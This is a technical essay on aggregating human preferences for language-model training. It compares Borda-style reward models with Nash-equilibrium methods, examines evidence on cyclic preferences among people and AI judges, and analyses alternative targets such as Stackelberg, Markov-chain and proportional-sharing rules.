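Someone can accept every theorem about the von Neumann winner and still prefer to train on a reward. They can argue that Borda scoring, the rule behind a fitted reward, is a sensible way to settle disagreements, and that one score per response is easier to work with than a prediction for every pair. They can also argue that solving the game changes little when scores fit people's preferences well. Whether scores fit well is an empirical question, and there is much less evidence on it than theory.

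### Borda scoring favours broadly acceptable answers

Maura-Rivero and colleagues used the example of five people with favourite colours to argue against rewards, but a defender of rewards can use it too. The von Neumann winner always answers blue, which two of the five people rank last. The fitted reward favours red, which everyone ranks first or second.

Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring breadth of acceptability. The Borda rule picks the compromise that no group strongly objects to and marks down answers that divide people. That seems reasonable for a product that gives the same answers to everyone. They also report the classic criticism that the rule favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

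Red's lead depends on green being among the options. The Borda rule infers how much a person prefers red to blue, or blue to red, from the number of options they rank between the two. This works only if the other options are a sensible basis for comparison. Defenders can reply that developers usually choose that basis well. If developers draw the compared responses from the model itself, a response's Borda score is the rate at which people prefer it to what the model would otherwise have written.

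### What a single score makes easier

When training uses a KL penalty, the size of the reward gap between two responses matters as well as their order, because a larger gap justifies moving further from the reference policy. But Bradley-Terry fitting bases the gap on how many people agree, not on how strongly they feel. If all 100 annotators slightly prefer one response to another, the fitted gap grows without limit. If they split 60 to 40 on a question they care about deeply, the gap is only 0.41. To learn how strongly people feel, a developer has to ask for something other than a choice, such as a rating.

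Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, compared ratings and choices made by language models acting as judges. They took pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations, and recorded which answer each of four open-weight models preferred. Another model then rewrote the losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering. When the judges compared the two answers directly, they switched to the rewritten one in about 35 per cent of cases. When they rated each answer separately from 1 to 7, they switched in about 9 per cent.

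In a second test, the two answers followed formatting instructions equally well, so the correct verdict was a tie. The ratings tied in 85 to 93 per cent of cases, but direct comparisons gave a tie in 2 to 7 per cent.

A judge that rarely tells answers apart will also rarely change its verdict, so the low switching rate doesn't prove that ratings are more accurate. Tripathi and colleagues say they did not measure accuracy in the MT-Bench test. Their result also supports ratings that a judge gives directly, whereas RLHF usually fits a reward model to comparisons, and that model learns whatever distracted the judge who made them.

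A score is also easier to use. Ranking 20 responses takes 20 scores but 190 pairwise predictions. Developers can sort responses by score and read the top ones to see what the reward favours. They can also add a second score, such as one for safety, to the first.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the score for each response and adds a vector to model cycles. The advantage of one response over another is the difference between their scores plus a term calculated from the two vectors. The computation required still grows only in proportion to the number of responses.

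They argue that a preference model needs a separate score even when cycles exist. In the simplest model without scores, each response is a point on a circle and beats every point in the half-circle clockwise from it. Three evenly spaced points then form a cycle. A fourth response could beat all three members of a cycle only if they lay within one half-circle, but points within a half-circle can't form a cycle. This model therefore cannot represent Liu and colleagues' example of a Condorcet winner above a three-way cycle. Huang and colleagues prove that adding dimensions helps, but that for any fixed number of dimensions there is some cycle whose members no single response can all beat. A model with a separate score can represent a response above any cycle by giving it a high enough score.

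On RewardBench 2, a test of whether reward models identify the better response, the combined model outperformed the scores-only version, by 1.23 per cent in the highlighted case. The small gain suggests that scores already capture most of what this benchmark measures. But most of its prompts have a correct answer, so it is poorly suited to detecting cycles.

### The first step toward the equilibrium

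Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, show how the reward solution and the equilibrium are related. They mainly propose a different training method, but they also analyse the regularised equilibrium of NLHF.

Write $M(y,z) = P(y \succ z) - \tfrac12$ for the margin of *y* over *z*. Give each response a score equal to its average margin against the reference policy:

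$$s(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[M(y,z)\big].$$

This is its Borda score minus one half, with opponents drawn from the reference policy. Every margin then splits into two parts:

$$M(y,z) \;=\; \underbrace{s(y) - s(z)}_{\text{what scores express}} \;+\; \underbrace{C(y,z)}_{\text{remainder}}.$$

In the running example, with a reference policy that gives each response a third of the time, the scores are 0.050 for A, −0.033 for B and −0.017 for C. A's score is 0.083 higher than B's, but its margin over B is 0.20, which leaves a remainder of 0.117. The remainders for B over C and for C over A are also 0.117. The example therefore combines a mild ranking, A over C over B, with an even game of rock-paper-scissors.

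Now let the policy start at $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and move repeatedly to the best reply against its own latest version, paying a KL penalty of weight β. The first move gives

$$\pi_1(y) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\, e^{\,s(y)/\beta}.$$

This is the RLHF solution with *s* as the reward. On the second move the opponent is $\pi_1$, and the remainder begins to matter. When the remainder is small,

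$$\pi_2(y) \;\approx\; \pi_1(y)\left(1 + \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi_1}\big[C(y,z)\big]\right).$$

A response therefore gains probability if it does better against the reward solution than the scores predict. Koriyama and Liang prove that all later moves and the equilibrium match this expression, with an error that is small compared with the remainder.

They measure the remainder by the largest error that the best possible scores leave. For the NLHF game, with $U(y,z) = M(y,z)/\beta$, this is

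$$\|U\|_{\oplus} \;=\; \inf_{f}\,\sup_{y,z}\,\big|\,U(y,z) - (f(y) - f(z))\,\big|.$$

With many responses, the best scores are hard to find, but checking triples gives a good estimate of the measure. Let Δ be the largest value of $|U(x,y) + U(y,z) + U(z,x)|$ over all triples. Score differences cancel when added around a triple, so only the part of U that the scores don't explain contributes to Δ. The measure always lies between Δ/3 and Δ. In the running example, the margins around the cycle add up to 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.35, and the measure is 0.35/(3β) ≈ 0.117/β.

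Dividing by β makes a large difference, as the following table shows for the running example.

| Penalty weight β | Measure of the remainder | Reward solution: A, B, C (rounded %) | Regularised equilibrium: A, B, C (rounded %) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 35, 32, 33 | 35, 32, 33 |
| 0.1 | 1.17 | 51, 22, 26 | 44, 21, 35 |
| toward 0 | grows without limit | 100, 0, 0 | 29, 14, 57 |

The reward solutions are less extreme than those in the first section because average margins are smaller than Bradley-Terry scores. At β = 1, solving the game changes each probability by at most about 0.1 percentage points. At β = 0.1, it raises C's probability by nine points, and the approximation, which gives 49, 16 and 35 per cent, is already rough. So the result supports using a learned reward only if the penalty is strong compared with the remainder, and Liu and colleagues note that it is typically small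 in practice.

Koriyama and Liang tested the approximation on 20 simulated responses, with preference probabilities built from random scores and random noise specific to each pair. The formula accurately predicted how the equilibrium differed from the reward solution. The simulation checks the mathematics, but its remainder comes from an assumed amount of noise, so it doesn't measure how large the remainder is for real people.

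We also can't find the remainder just by counting cycles. In Maura-Rivero and colleagues' colour example, the margins are 0.10 for blue over red, 0.50 for red over green and −0.10 for green over blue. They add up to 0.50, so the remainder is 0.167, which is larger than in the running example even though the majority preferences contain no cycle. This remainder also explains why the reward maximiser and the von Neumann winner choose different colours. Even a population that fits the Bradley-Terry model exactly has some remainder in its margins, because win rates level off near 0 and 1. The remainder disappears if the game uses log-odds instead of win rates as its payoff, but the game is then no longer about how often people prefer an answer.

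### When one person's choices go in a circle

Preference data can contain cycles because individuals contradict themselves, because consistent people disagree with each other, or because an AI judge or preference model used in place of people makes mistakes. Developers need to know the cause, since they may want a policy to reflect real disagreement but have no reason to reproduce mistakes.

The classic experiment on individuals is Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969). He used five gambles with prizes from $4.00 to $5.00. As the prize rose, the chance of winning fell from 11 in 24 to 7 in 24. Participants saw the chances as shaded parts of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. After a first session with 18 students, Tversky kept eight who showed signs of cyclic preferences, and each of them compared every pair 20 times. Most usually chose the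 larger prize when the two gambles were neighbours, but the better chance when the gambles were at opposite ends of the range. The experiment shows that a person's preferences can form a cycle, but it doesn't show how common cycles are, because Tversky selected participants for this tendency.

Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober questioned even that conclusion in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011). A person may rank the options consistently on every occasion but change their ranking from one occasion to the next. Over many trials, someone who adopted the running example's four rankings 30, 30, 25 and 15 per cent of the time would choose A over B, B over C and C over A more often than not, without ever holding a cyclic preference.

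Any ranking of three options satisfies one or two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". So if a person only switches between rankings, the frequencies of these three choices must add up to between 1 and 2. In the running example they add up to 1.85. Regenwetter and his co-authors applied this kind of test to Tversky's data and to more than 20 other studies, and found that many of the data sets were compatible with switching between rankings.

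These experiments used simple options, often gambles. Answers from a language model differ in accuracy, length, tone and much else, which gives people more ways to shift their attention from one pair to the next. Data with only one comparison per annotator can't show whether a person's preferences form a cycle, because that takes at least three comparisons by the same person.

### When consistent people disagree

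The same arithmetic limits the strength of cycles that arise when consistent annotators disagree. Such cycles can be common, but the preference probabilities around a three-way cycle add up to at most 2, so the average majority in the cycle is at most two thirds. The remainder for any three responses is then at most one sixth before we divide by β. The colour example reaches this limit.

To estimate how common they are, Liu and colleagues simulated populations with three responses, treating every way of dividing annotators among the six possible rankings as equally likely. About 6 per cent of the populations had a cycle. They also prove that cycles become nearly certain as the number of responses grows. The theorem assumes at least three annotators, each of whom draws a complete ranking at random and independently of the others. It covers two models of how they draw it:

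- Under *impartial culture*, a standard assumption in voting theory, every possible ranking is equally likely.
- Under the *Luce model*, response *i* has a positive weight $\lambda_i$. The annotator fills the ranking from the top, each time choosing among the remaining responses with probabilities proportional to their weights. All weights lie between two fixed positive numbers.

In both cases, the probability that *n* responses contain at least one cycle is at least

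$$1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

for some positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$. In the Luce model, the constants depend on the number of annotators and the limits on the weights.

A short calculation shows why the probability rises so fast. It assumes three annotators under impartial culture and divides the responses into separate groups of three. The annotators' rankings of a group can combine in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 equally likely ways, of which 12 produce a cycle, a chance of 1 in 18. The groups are independent, so with 300 responses, which make 100 groups, the chance that none contains a cycle is $(17/18)^{100}$, about 0.3 per cent.

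A Condorcet winner also becomes rare in these models. Liu and colleagues find that, ignoring logarithmic factors, its probability falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ with three annotators and nearly in proportion to $1/n$ with large panels. They conclude that rewards cannot fully capture human preferences.

The Luce model doesn't support so strong a conclusion. In that model, a randomly drawn annotator prefers response *i* to response *j* with probability

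$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i + \lambda_j} \;=\; \sigma(\log\lambda_i - \log\lambda_j),$$

which is exactly the Bradley-Terry model with reward $\log \lambda_i$. So the population from which the annotators come has no cycles at all, and a reward represents its preferences perfectly. Under impartial culture, every pair is tied in the population. The theorem's cycles appear because a panel is a small sample. Its majority sometimes differs from the population's, and with enough responses some of these accidents form a cycle. Larger panels make accidents rare between responses with clearly different weights. But as the number of responses grows within fixed limits, more and more of them have nearly equal weights, and the accidents continue among those.

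A developer who wants to serve the wider population should ignore such cycles. They matter only if the panel's own preferences are the target, as they might be for a committee of five medical experts. The theorem also doesn't identify which answers form a cycle. A cycle among three poor answers makes no difference to either method, since neither would give those answers.

Real annotators probably don't draw their rankings this way. On a factual question, most people rank correct answers above wrong ones, which makes cycles less likely. If annotators differ only in how long they like an answer to be, and each prefers answers closer to their own ideal length, there is no cycle. Duncan Black showed that the median annotator's favorite answer then beats the others. For cycles to persist across a whole population, groups of people must weigh several qualities differently.

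There is some evidence of such groups. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, reanalysed human choices from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should sacrifice in an accident. They fitted a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, each with its own scores. If people followed the Luce model, one set of scores would be enough, but fitting the human data took the equivalent of about 2.6 sets. In the largest component, which covered 59 per cent of comparisons, choices favoured sparing children and pregnant women. In the second, which covered 26 per cent, they favoured sparing law-abiding and high-status people, such as doctors and executives. A third component covered the remaining 15 per cent.

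So people seem to disagree in a structured way that the Luce model leaves out, but this structure doesn't imply cycles. If each component were a firm ranking, the one with 59 per cent would decide every majority vote, and majority preferences would contain no cycles. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that nothing outside the fitted model confirms that the components are real.

Nobody seems to know how often human judgements of language-model answers form cycles. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that there is no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences. A year later, Huang and colleagues constructed artificial cyclic data from UltraFeedback, an existing preference dataset, to test their model.

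### When an AI judge goes in a circle

AI judges are easier to study than human annotators because researchers can ask them about every pair as often as they like. Developers also use them in place of people to label training data, so their inconsistencies can end up in the game that a policy is trained to solve.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) compared three models' answers to each instruction in AlpacaEval, a common test of instruction following. An LLM judge saw each pair of answers in both orders, and the researchers averaged its verdicts. The table below shows how often the three averaged verdicts formed a cycle.

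| Gaps in quality between first and second, and second and third model | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Large, large | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| Large, small | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| Small, large | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| Small, small | 8.5% | 20.9% |

A judge that tossed a coin for each of the three pairs would produce a cycle in two of the eight possible outcomes, or 25 per cent of the time. GPT-3.5-Turbo did only slightly better, mainly because its preferences depended on the order of the answers. On more than 96 per cent of instructions, swapping the order reversed its preference for at least one pair. GPT-4-Turbo, the stronger judge, produced far fewer cycles, and it produced the most when the three models were of similar quality.

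Averaging GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over both orders of each pair reduced cycles by 17 to 44 per cent compared with showing each pair in one random order. But some cycles remained even on instructions where the order didn't affect its preferences.

Cycles disappeared when Xu and colleagues averaged over all instructions and compared 20 models by their overall win rates, but a small remainder was left. GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68 per cent of the time, so GPT-4-Turbo should have beaten Claude 3 Opus at the same rate. It won 72 per cent of the time. On the scale of margins, the remainder is 0.013, about a ninth of the one in the running example. These averages offer little reassurance about a reward used in training, because a policy answers one prompt at a time, and cycles that cancel out across prompts still affect the best answer to each.

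A more accurate judge can produce more cycles. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* reports that GPT-4o was less intransitive than the weaker Llama-3.1-8B, but that judges became both more accurate and more intransitive when they reasoned in writing before comparing two answers. Xu and colleagues also found more cycles with written reasoning, even though it made the judges less sensitive to the order of the answers.

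Those judges date from 2023 and 2024. Chawla and colleagues tested seven open-weight models, some released in 2026, on four tasks with 50 items each. The models chose the funnier of two jokes, which person to sacrifice in a Moral Machine dilemma, the larger of two American cities, and the isotope with the longer half-life. Each model compared every pair in both orders and with four wordings of the question.

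The researchers looked for violations of *strong stochastic transitivity*, which requires that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A beats C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. If A beats B 80% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and A beats C only 60% of the time, the condition is violated even though there is no cycle. The test therefore detects milder departures from a single scale than those Xu and colleagues counted. In nearly every combination of model and task, the violations were larger than random noise around a single ranking could explain. They remained significant when the researchers analyzed each combination of wording and order separately.

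Some of the violations were full cycles. GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

On the factual tasks, such inconsistencies can only be mistakes. Denver is the nineteenth-largest American city, but the mixture fitted to DeepSeek-R1 14B placed it third in two rankings and forty-first in the most common one. About 14 per cent of the triples that included Denver violated the condition, compared with 6 per cent of all triples. Newer models weren't always more consistent. A single ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B on three of the tasks, but the jokes required the equivalent of about three.

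Mistakes of this kind strengthen the case for a reward. Suppose that the running example's table came from an AI judge, and that people actually prefer A to C by 55 to 45 instead of the reverse. A is then the Condorcet winner. But because of this one error of ten percentage points, the equilibrium answers A only 2/7 of the time, and people would prefer always answering A to this mixture by 56 to 44. The fitted reward still ranks A first, because it averages over all of A's contests and A's large win against B outweighs the error. Neither averaging nor the game protects against a mistake that affects every comparison in the same direction, such as a bias toward long answers.

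### The data that would settle the question

Measuring the remainder in human judgements of real model answers would make the disagreement much narrower. A dataset with one pair of responses per prompt can't be used for this, because a cycle needs at least three responses. Establishing a narrow majority also takes many annotators. With 100 randomly chosen people, a split of 55 to 45 has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the cycle in the running example could easily be due to chance in who was sampled. With 400 people, the standard error falls to 2.5 points.

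A suitable study could take a few hundred ordinary prompts, including some on contested moral and political questions, and draw six responses to each from a current model. For each prompt, about 400 people would compare all 15 pairs in random order and repeat a few of them on another day. The repeated pairs would show how often people change their minds, and each person's full set of choices would show whether their own preferences form cycles. If a cycle among the first 200 people also appeared among the other 200, it would probably reflect real disagreement. Having AI judges compare the same pairs would show how many of the judges' cycles also occur among people.

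The responses should come from one model late in its training. Xu and colleagues found the most cycles with GPT-4-Turbo when the competing answers were of similar quality, as they are in self-play. The study should report the share of prompts without a Condorcet winner, the size of the remainder, and how often the best rival beats the response with the highest Borda score. If that rival rarely wins more than 51 or 52 per cent of the time, developers lose almost nothing by using a reward that ignores cycles. If it often wins 55 or 60 per cent on contested prompts, they would have good reason to solve the game for those prompts, even if a reward is enough for the rest.

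## The case for a different game or a different rule

Some critics agree that a single reward loses information about people's preferences, but they reject the equilibrium of a simultaneous two-player game. They object that this equilibrium is designed for a worst-case opponent that no user resembles, involves only one opponent, depends only on average preferences, and doesn't divide probability among answers in proportion to their support. Papers from 2025 and 2026 propose five alternatives, which lead to very different policies in the running example when there is no KL penalty.

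| Target | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann winner | 29% | 14% | 57% |
| Leader who answers before a follower | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Markov chain from answer to answer | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Game with three players and three answers on display | 46% | 13% | 41% |
| Game between players who count only their worst contest | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Probability in proportion to possible support | 39% | 26% | 35% |

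### A leader and a follower

In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2026) object that the equilibrium is random whenever no response beats all the others, a drawback when users need consistent answers. They also point out that developers train on many people's preferences, but a deployed model answers one person, who can reject an answer and ask for another.

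Their players therefore take turns. A leader answers the prompt, and a follower, who sees both the prompt and the leader's answer, tries to give one that people prefer. Economists call this a Stackelberg game. The leader's policy π and the follower's policy ω solve

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\omega}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\omega(\cdot\mid x,y)}[P(y\succ z)]+\beta_F\,\mathrm{KL}(\omega\,\|\,\omega_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]-\beta_L\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big].$$

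Each player has its own reference policy and penalty weight. If both weights are positive and the leader's reference policy can produce every response, the game has exactly one solution.

In the running example without penalties, the follower replies to A with C, to B with A, and to C with B. The leader then wins 45 per cent of comparisons with A, 30 with B and 40 with C, so it should always answer A. Randomising doesn't help, because the follower sees the answer itself and not just the probabilities. A leader who plays the von Neumann winner wins only

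$$\tfrac{1}{7}\,(2\times 0.45+1\times 0.30+4\times 0.40)=0.40.$$

The leader picks the response with the highest worst-case win rate. If there is a Condorcet winner, both the leader and the von Neumann winner select it. Otherwise, the leader is more consistent than the von Neumann winner but can lose on average, as it does by 55 to 45 against a rival that always answers C.

Defenders of the equilibrium can also point out that the leader may choose a response that loses to every other. Suppose 300 annotators divide equally among the rankings A over B over C, B over C over A, and C over A over B. Suppose also that there is a response D, which 49 annotators in each group of 100 rank first and the other 51 rank last. A, B and C each lose to one of the others by two to one, so their worst-case win rate is 0.33. D loses to each of them by only 51 to 49, so its worst-case win rate is 0.49. The leader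 therefore always answers D, which lies outside the Smith set, while the von Neumann winner chooses A, B and C with probability one third each. Someone who favours the leader's rule could reply that D is the first choice of 49 per cent of people, while A, B and C are each the first choice of only 17 per cent.

Pásztor and colleagues put more weight on what happens when a user asks again. The follower then improves on the latest answer, so in the running example the user sees A, then C, then B. People get their favourite after 1.85 answers on average. With repeated independent draws from the von Neumann winner, the average is 4.1, mainly because people who like B best need seven draws on average.

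Much of this advantage comes from not repeating answers. A model that draws from the equilibrium but skips answers it has already given also reaches every user's favourite by the third answer. The follower moves toward answers the population prefers to the last one, which may not fix what this user disliked about it. When the last answer is a Condorcet winner, the follower's best reply is to repeat it. In the colour example, the two people who rank red first would ask again and keep getting blue. The KL penalty reduces this problem by keeping the follower's answers somewhat random.

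The follower's advantage requires generating a second answer each time. In Pásztor and colleagues' tests, the leader's first answers did about as well as those of an NLHF policy, and the gain came from the follower's revision.

### Moving from answer to answer

Koriyama and Liang argue that the equilibrium is too pessimistic because it is optimized against the most damaging rival. They doubt that this is always the right aim for fine-tuning a model that people simply use.

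A defender can answer that the rival is an alternative model rather than a hostile user, and that its win rate averages over all annotators. In the running example, always answering A loses to C because 55 of 100 ordinary people prefer C. The Stackelberg game is also harsher than NLHF, since its adversary sees the answer before replying. But the complaint has some force, because most users never compare the model with the rival that beats it most often, and a developer may reasonably care more about typical alternatives.

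Koriyama and Liang propose a target without an adversary. Let $U(y,x)$ measure how strongly people prefer *y* to *x*, for instance by the logarithm of the odds. From a current response *x*, draw the next response *y* with probability

$$K(x \to y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{\,U(y,x)}.$$

Repeating this step gives a *Markov chain*, a random process whose next state depends only on the current one. The share of time that the chain spends on each response settles down to a *stationary distribution* μ, which satisfies

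$$\mu(y)=\sum_{x}\mu(x)\,K(x\to y).$$

This distribution is the target. If differences between scores explain *U* completely, it is the same as the RLHF solution.

In the running example, with an even reference policy and log-odds for *U*, the odds that people prefer the next response to A are 0.43 for B and 1.22 for C, and a repeat of A counts as 1. The chain therefore moves from A to C with probability 0.46, to B with probability 0.16, and otherwise stays at A. In the long run it spends 39 per cent of its time on A, 28 per cent on B and 33 per cent on C. The regularised equilibrium for the same *U* puts 40 per cent on A, 27 per cent on B and 33 per cent on C.

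Koriyama and Liang prove that the two targets agree closely when the remainder that scores can't explain is small. In that case pessimism makes almost no difference, which weakens their objection to the equilibrium.

The targets diverge when preferences count for more relative to the reference policy. Multiplying *U* by a large number makes the chain almost always move to the response that beats the current one by the largest margin. In the running example, it cycles from A to C to B and back to A, spending a third of its time on each regardless of the margins. A rival that always answers A beats this even split 55 per cent of the time.

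The chain can even spend most of its time away from a Condorcet winner. If 52% of the earlier population of 300 instead rank D first and 48% rank it last, D beats every other response. But people prefer D to A only narrowly, while they prefer C to A by two to one, so the chain mostly keeps going around the cycle.

| Multiplier on log-odds | D's share in the Markov chain | D's share in the regularised equilibrium |
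|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24% | 27% |
| 5 | 6% | 33% |
| Without limit | 0% | 100% |

Even in the first row, the chain gives D slightly less probability than A, B or C. Koriyama and Liang leave the question of which voting axioms the method satisfies to future work, but this example shows that it does not always choose a Condorcet winner when one exists.

They also leave the implementation for later. A developer would have to build a sampler that takes one answer and produces another with the right probabilities. They expect the sampler to be worth the effort because the developer needs to build it only once and can then apply it repeatedly, including when a user asks for a better answer.

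### Several rivals at once

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, argue that a two-player game suffers from a "single-opponent bias". Real alignment, they say, involves diverse annotators, several criteria and many earlier versions of a model. They let *n* policies compete, and each maximises

$$J_i=\mathbb{E}\big[P\big(y_i\succ\{y_j\}_{j\neq i}\big)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_i\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

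where the first term is the probability that people prefer player *i*'s response to the whole group of other responses. If all players use the same policy and there is no penalty, each wins a share of 1/*n*.

Defenders of NLHF answer that its second player can already represent any number of models. For example, a rival policy can be a mixture of twenty checkpoints, and its win rate is the average of theirs. Since the von Neumann winner wins at least half the time against each checkpoint, it also wins at least half the time against the mixture. Adding players doesn't represent diverse annotators either, because each payoff is still an average over all annotators.

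The update rule in Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization bears this out. It uses averages of pairwise win rates:

$$\pi_i^{(t+1)}(y)\;\propto\;\Big(\prod_{j\neq i}\pi_j^{(t)}(y)\Big)^{\frac{1}{n-1}}\exp\Big(\frac{\eta}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}P\big(y\succ\pi_j^{(t)}\big)\Big),$$

where η is the step size. If all players start from the same policy, they remain identical, and the rule becomes

$$\pi^{(t+1)}(y)\;\propto\;\pi^{(t)}(y)\,e^{\,\eta P(y\succ\pi^{(t)})},$$

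which is ordinary two-player self-play. The extra players have an effect only if they differ, as in the version of the method that uses a weighted set of earlier policies as opponents. That may help training, but it is not evidence for a different target.

The target does change if people see several answers side by side and choose one. Suppose three players each show one response to the annotators of the running example, and identical responses split their votes. In one equilibrium, every player answers A 46 per cent of the time, B 13 per cent and C 41 per cent. A does better than in the two-player game because first choices now matter. When all three responses are shown, 45 of the 100 annotators choose A, 30 choose B and 25 choose C.

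For a product that shows users several drafts, this may be the better model, but it loses the guarantee that made the von Neumann winner attractive. Ge, Wang and colleagues note in *Securing Equal Share* that equilibria in games with more than two players are neither unique nor safe from exploitation. In the three-player example, the equilibrium policy wins a third of the contests against copies of itself, but only about 26 per cent when one rival always answers A and the other always answers C.

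### What an average win rate hides

Giving a disastrous answer to one prompt in a hundred lowers an assistant's win rate by at most one percentage point. In *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026) argue that NLHF inherits this weakness from RLHF, since both optimise an average. Defenders of the equilibrium can reply that developers can handle rare disasters separately, with safety filters or a second objective, but they can't claim that the von Neumann winner prevents such disasters.

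Horwitz and colleagues replace the average with a *convex risk measure*, a tool from mathematical finance for taking into account how bad the worse outcomes are as well as the average. Write $\mathcal{R}$ for a version that gives higher values to better outcomes. Their equilibrium satisfies

$$\pi^{*}(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathcal{R}_{z\sim\pi^{*}}\big[P(y\succ z)\big]\Big).$$

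If $\mathcal{R}$ is the ordinary average, this is the regularised equilibrium of NLHF. Otherwise, a response loses value when its win rate depends heavily on the opponent's response.

In the running example, A, B and C each win 50 per cent on average against the von Neumann winner, but against any single answer A never falls below 45 per cent, while C can fall to 40 and B to 30. A cautious player therefore shifts probability from B toward A. In the extreme case, where only the worst contest counts, the solution with an even reference policy and β = 0.1 is A 55 per cent, B 12 per cent and C 33 per cent, compared with 44, 21 and 35 for the ordinary regularised equilibrium. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the policy always answers A, which is also the Stackelberg leader's choice and loses 55–45 to C.

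Horwitz and colleagues also complain that a response that divides people sharply can have the same average as one that most find acceptable. Their main analysis doesn't remove this problem, because it applies the risk measure to the opponent's responses after annotators' preferences have already been averaged into probabilities. Seventy firm supporters and thirty firm opponents produce the same 0.70 as a hundred people who each choose the response seven times in ten, and therefore the same solution. The full version of the method can also apply a risk measure across groups of annotators or types of harm. This could distinguish the two cases, but the developer would need separate preference estimates for each group. The method addresses variation in outcomes, not doubt about whether the preference model is accurate.

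Estimating risk is also harder than estimating an average. With *m* sampled opponent responses, the usual estimate of a risk measure has a bias that can be as large as a constant divided by *m*, and further training doesn't remove it. Horwitz and colleagues add a second estimator to track and subtract this bias. Their fast convergence result also requires a KL penalty strong enough to offset the distortion the risk measure introduces. They report no significant loss of win rate in their experiments, but a developer still has to decide which risks to count and how much weight to give them.

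### Sharing probability in proportion to support

When 51 people in 100 prefer one of two responses, RLHF and NLHF without a penalty both give it all the probability. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, object that this misrepresents a nearly even split, and that the result would reverse if two people changed their minds. They want each response's probability to match the share of people who rank it first. Voting theorists call this rule *random dictatorship*, because it is equivalent to drawing one person at random and adopting their favourite.

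Pairwise comparisons don't contain enough information to apply it. Replace the 100 annotators of the running example with these:

| Annotators | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | A | B | C |
| 15 | B | A | C |
| 15 | B | C | A |
| 40 | C | A | B |

The preference probabilities are the same as before, but the first-choice shares of A, B and C are now 30, 30 and 40 per cent instead of 45, 30 and 25. No method that uses only the comparisons can match the first-choice shares of both populations.

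The comparisons do set an upper limit. Everyone who ranks *y* first prefers it to every rival, so *y*'s first-choice share can't exceed its worst win rate,

$$u(y)=\min_{z\neq y}P(y\succ z).$$

Kim and colleagues assign probabilities in proportion to these limits:

$$\pi(y)=\frac{u(y)}{\sum_{z}u(z)}.$$

In the running example, the limits are 0.45, 0.30 and 0.40, which add up to 1.15. The policy answers A 39 per cent of the time, B 26 per cent and C 35 per cent. Since no first-choice share exceeds its limit, the policy gives every response at least 1/1.15, or 87 per cent, of its first-choice share in either population.

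The limits are the same worst-case win rates that the Stackelberg leader compares. Kim and colleagues connect the two rules by multiplying each $u(y)$ by $e^{\kappa u(y)}$ before dividing up the probability. At κ = 0 this gives the proportional policy. As κ grows, the policy concentrates on the response with the highest limit, as the leader does. Kim and colleagues identify this end point as the minimax Condorcet method, a rule from voting theory.

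Proportional sharing also reduces the gain from misreporting preferences. If the 15 annotators who rank A over C over B pretend to rank A over B over C, B's reported majority over C grows to 75–25, and the von Neumann winner's probability of answering A rises from 29 to 50 per cent. Under the proportional rule, the probability of A rises only from 39 to 45 per cent. Kim and colleagues prove that a group making up a share *w* of the population can never raise its favourite's probability above $(1+w)/2$ by misreporting.

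The drawback appears when there is a Condorcet winner. In the colour example, the worst win rates are 0.6 for blue, 0.4 for red and 0 for green, so the policy answers blue 60 per cent of the time and red 40 per cent. These match the first-choice shares, but always answering blue beats this policy by 54 to 46. Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can both guarantee some probability to every response with first-choice support and always give a Condorcet winner all the probability. In their test on film ratings, the proportional policy won 60 per cent of comparisons with a random choice of film, while NLHF won 77 per cent.

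Defenders of the von Neumann winner can add that proportional sharing doesn't match answers to the people who prefer them, because the policy draws a colour without knowing who is asking. A randomly chosen person gets their favourite with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, compared with 0.60 if the model always answers blue. People who like red gain, but people who like blue lose more in total. The case for proportional sharing therefore has to rest on fairness between groups, or on the value of letting users see minority answers, rather than on satisfying more people.

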